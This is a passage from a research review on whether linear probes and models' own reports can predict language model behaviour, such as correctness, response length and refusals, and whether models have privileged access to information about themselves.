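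The wording of the problems explains much of this, since word counts alone correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty. The labels also differ in quality. The human scores draw on large numbers of students, while each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B comes from five attempts and can take only six values. Noise in those rates limits how well any probe can predict them.

As reasoning effort rose, the correlation between human difficulty scores and the difficulty the probe predicted for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. This is some evidence that the probe used information specific to the model, but it also had the advantage of being trained on the model's own results. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, including ones it solved reliably,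 so the length of its reasoning was a poor predictor of failure.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to decide which model should answer each mathematics problem. They chose among Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. For each candidate $i$, the system subtracts a penalty for cost from the predicted probability of success, then picks the candidate with the highest value of

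$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda c_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probe's prediction, $c_i$ is the candidate's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, the system matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less. On AIME 2025, it matched that model's accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75.

On GSM8K, the system selected Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was 94.5% accurate and cost $0.34. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort was 94.4% accurate and cost $2.40. Someone could have made the same saving without a probe by comparing the two models on a sample of problems and using the cheaper one for the whole dataset. The cost formula also includes only output, although the system has to run every candidate model on the prompt to get the probes' predictions.

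### Why the results on wrong answers conflict

The number of possible answers is one important difference between the experiments. On Ashok and May's two-option questions, Llama could guess right half the time. Suppose Llama reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 right. A probe that detected guessing perfectly would predict 40 errors, but only 20 would occur. Its accuracy would be 80%, no better than always predicting a correct answer. Most mathematics problems have open-ended answers, so a guess is nearly always wrong and the same probe would predict errors almost perfectly.

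The choice of measure could add to the conflict. Ashok and May report accuracy for this experiment, while Lugoloobi and colleagues report AUROC. In the two-option example, the probe's accuracy equals the baseline, but its AUROC would be 0.875, which looks far better. The difference in measures can explain the conflict only if Ashok and May left right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. With equal numbers of each, the same probe's accuracy would be 87.5%, well above chance.

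A linear probe may also be the wrong tool for predicting errors on two-option questions. One number in the hidden state might be strongly positive when Llama is likely to choose option A, strongly negative when it is likely to choose B, and near zero when the two are about equally likely. A linear probe could use this number to predict Llama's choice. Errors would be most common near zero, though, and a linear probe's output can't peak there because it can only rise or fall steadily as the number increases. A small neural network could learn that pattern, and Dong and colleagues used small neural networks to predict correctness. On open-ended problems, the hidden state may contain a measure of difficulty that runs from easy to hard, which a linear probe can read.

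The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Dong and colleagues also used Llama models. Selecting layers and tokens may have helped Lugoloobi and colleagues, since Ashok and May used layer 18 by default. The range of difficulty could also matter, because MATH includes both routine exercises and hard competition problems, which are easier to tell apart than two grade-school science questions.

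Researchers could test these explanations by asking one model the same factual questions with and without two answer options, then training linear and nonlinear probes on each set of results. If only the linear probe for the two-option questions failed, the likely cause would be the combination of task format and probe type. If every probe failed on both versions, Ashok and May's explanation would be more convincing.

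## Whether the probes show self-knowledge

According to the title of Ashok and May's paper, language models can predict their own behavior. In the experiments, though, a separate classifier makes the predictions, and Llama never receives them. Self-knowledge could mean any of three things here:

- The model's activations contain information about what it will do.
- Some of that information is specific to the model, so an observer couldn't get it from the question or from a different model.
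- The model can use the information itself, for example to tell someone in advance what it will do.

A probe that predicts Llama will choose option B on the osteoclast question, using activations from the end of the prompt, shows only that those activations contain information about the choice. If the information is specific to Llama, the probe should also do well on questions where other models choose differently. If Llama can use the information, it should be able to name its choice before it writes the explanation. One success on the osteoclast question would prove little, because B is the correct answer and any well-informed observer might guess it.

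Ashok and May's design can test whether Llama's activations on the prompt contain information about its later behavior. Their labels record Llama's own behavior, so a probe could learn things that are true only of Llama. To find out how much of what it learned is specific to Llama, they would need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the question, or with one that reads another model's activations. Their design can't show whether Llama itself uses the information the probe reads.

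### Predicting from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that predictions of whether a model will answer a factual question correctly often depend on question-side cues. These are features of the question that predict the outcome without any information about the model's current state. For example, if Llama is worse at history than at science, a classifier can predict many of its errors by recognizing history questions. It can also recognize yes-or-no questions, which a model gets right half the time by guessing.

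To measure the effect of these cues, Seo and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters, to convert each question into a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Sentence-BERT has little factual knowledge and no access to Llama's activations, so they attribute the classifier's success to the question. They call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect and subtract it from the score of a probe on Llama's hidden states:

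$$\text{self-awareness} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{hidden states}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{question only}}$$

The question-only classifier had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on the six datasets. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it scored 0.83 and the hidden-state probe scored 0.89. The question-only classifier therefore achieved about 84% of the probe's lead over chance without using Llama's hidden states.

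Seo and colleagues then regrouped ParaRel so that the test questions covered subjects absent from the training questions. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.70 and the question-only score to 0.58, so the difference between them roughly doubled. On Explain, a dataset that requires long answers, the same change more than halved the difference, so removing a shortcut doesn't always make model-specific information easier to find.

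The subtraction can overestimate or underestimate self-awareness. Sentence-BERT's embeddings may lack information that a larger model would extract from the question, such as how obscure a person is. The formula would then count Llama's better understanding of the question as self-awareness. The estimate would be too low if Llama's hidden state encodes that Llama doesn't know an answer and the topic also makes an error likely, because the formula would attribute that overlap to the question.

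Seo and colleagues also object to using SelfAware, one of the datasets in Ashok and May's refusal experiments, to test self-knowledge. Its creators labeled each question answerable or unanswerable, and the labels are the same for every model. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts as unanswerable for a small model, a large one or a person, and recognizing such questions requires reading comprehension.

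This objection doesn't apply directly to Ashok and May, because they used Llama's actual decisions as labels. But if, on 92% of the questions, Llama followed its instructions about when to decline, a classifier that recognized unanswerable questions perfectly would predict Llama's decisions with 92% consistency, even with no information about Llama. A better test would use only the unanswerable questions and check whether the probe can pick out the ones that Llama answers anyway.

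### Predicting from another model's activations

Another large language model is a more demanding comparison than Sentence-BERT, because it should represent nearly everything about the question that Llama does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. For example, to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, they trained one linear probe on Llama's hidden states for the question and others on Qwen's and Gemma's.

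They treat a hidden state $h$ as a combination of two parts:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part represents features of the question that any model could detect, such as its subject, while the private part represents the model's own state, such as whether it has retrieved the relevant fact from memory. If the private part helps to predict correctness, a probe on the model's own activations should predict it more accurately than the best probe on another model's activations.

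On the full test sets, a model's own activations usually didn't predict its behavior better than another model's activations did. Gemma's own activations gave a small advantage on factual questions, but for Llama and Qwen another model's activations worked about as well. None of the three had an advantage in mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would answer a factual question correctly would therefore be right about Llama about 80% of the time, even if it had no information about Llama. So Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

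On these questions, a model's own activations helped with facts but not with mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. The gains in AUROC itself were smaller. In an analysis that added the larger Qwen3 32B, the statistically significant gains on factual questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and reached 0.081 at the best layer.

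The averaged results also imply that, even where the gain was significant, the model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.58, which is close to chance. The test is especially hard for the other model's probe, because when the two models disagree, any private information about Gemma's success points to the wrong prediction for Llama. Part of the gain may therefore come from misleading information in Gemma's activations. The result is still evidence that at least one of the models has private information, but it doesn't measure how useful that information would be on an ordinary mix of questions.

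The contrast between facts and mathematics plausibly arises because whether a model remembers a particular fact depends on its training, while a long calculation is hard for most models. Lugoloobi and colleagues' word-count baselines also suggest that some of a problem's difficulty is visible in its wording. The advantage on factual questions appeared only after the early layers and grew in later ones, as it would if it came from recalling facts.

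All these probes predicted correctness, whereas Ashok and May's mostly predicted which option Llama would choose. Ashok and May could run a similar test by training a second probe on Mistral's activations to predict Llama's choices, then comparing the two probes on questions where Llama and Mistral choose different options.

### Can a model report what a probe can read?

Dong and colleagues, whose probes predicted response length from the prompt, also asked models to estimate it. They told instruction-trained models to give the expected number of tokens before answering, and showed base models examples with the correct lengths. They compared each estimate with the length of a response the model wrote in a separate run. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths. Most instruction-trained models did only slightly better, and the probes did far better than either kind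 of model.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more about their responses than they can explicitly access. But the comparison favors the probes, which had learned from many examples of each model's response lengths, while the instruction-trained models had none. People also rarely measure their writing in tokens, so a model has had little opportunity to learn to make these estimates.

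Models are much better at predicting refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings, and then made the same requests in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behavior correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama mostly erred by predicting too many refusals.

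The predictions were less accurate when a model's behavior depended on the wording. If a model refuses a request in one wording out of three, always predicting compliance is right 67% of the time. On requests that the models refused 20% to 40% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 was right 78% of the time, Sonnet 4 75%, GPT-5.2 66% and Llama 56%. Only the two Sonnet models clearly did better than always predicting compliance. Gondil reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and infers that behavior is rarely ambiguous. But three wordings normally can't produce a rate in that range.

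The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which could serve the same purpose as a probe's threshold. Sonnet 4.5 gave the top rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Only 76.3% of Llama's top-rated predictions were correct, which is lower than its overall accuracy.

These results show that models can often report whether they will refuse, but not that the reports rely on private information. Most people could guess that a model will refuse a clearly harmful request and answer a clearly harmless one, and Gondil didn't test whether another model could predict the refusals equally well.

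*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel et al., 2026) compares a probe with a model's own reports on the same information. The researchers gave a list of nine sentences to OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. While the model processed the list, they added a large artificial signal to its activations for one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. They also trained a linear probe to identify it from the activations at the point where the model would answer.

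Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, a probe could find the sentence 37% of the time. A probe's success is therefore poor evidence that a model can report the same information.

The model's later success is also limited evidence of introspection. The added signal was four times the typical size of an activation and left an obvious trace, so finding it is much easier than explaining a chain of reasoning. When Rubin and colleagues moved the signal from the first layer to the seventh, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. As in Dong and colleagues' comparison, only the probe had labeled examples to learn from.

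### The dispute over privileged access

A model could predict its own behavior correctly from general knowledge of how language models behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set out the test that later studies use to rule this out. They trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first one's behavior from the same kind of examples. If the first model predicts better than the second, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same inputs and training data lacks. Kadavath and colleagues had tried a similar comparison in 2022, with mixed but mostly positive results.

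Binder and colleagues asked models to predict simple properties of short responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4% versus 36.6%). With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

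In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

The advantage disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether a model would change its answer under influences such as a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Even after training, models failed to predict the length of their responses, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its response, which might work for a word but not for a whole review. Ashok and May's probes predict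 what happens later in a response, where this kind of self-prediction was weakest.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey describes an objection to the test. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Researchers who tested this found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity explains. Lindsey still attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but says the advantage doesn't show that the model is aware of its own processing.

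Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found support for privileged access in models' explanations. They had 18 models make binary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide if some details changed. Seeing the explanation reduced the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation reduced errors by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the replacement did, and it had an advantage in all five families.

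Some of that advantage could come from reasoning that the model wrote before its answer and that the other models never saw. Mayne and colleagues reply that the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five. A more serious objection is that the other models weren't trained on the behavior of the model they were standing in for. Binder and colleagues' test includes that training, because otherwise the advantage may reflect ordinary familiarity with the model's behavior.

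Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does, and found no advantage. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other. Each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model and only read the conversation, did about as well or slightly better.

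*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also reports evidence against privileged access. Models used a record of their past behavior to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, and their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behavior from the same records and reached 0.28. Sonnet may be a better forecaster, but the models also predicted themselves no better from their own records than from another model's, which a difference in forecasting skill can't explain.

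Karvonen and colleagues give two possible reasons why their result differs from earlier positive ones. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only in some experiments. Or their varied task may need more training data, because a model has to learn general patterns of behavior before it can benefit from private information. Other researchers had found an advantage with the same two models in a narrower task, predicting whether a hint in the prompt had changed an answer.

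Ashuach and colleagues' work suggests another reply. If Qwen and Llama usually respond to an edit in the same way, each can predict the other's response from its own likely response. Self-prediction might then have an advantage only on edits that affect the two models differently.
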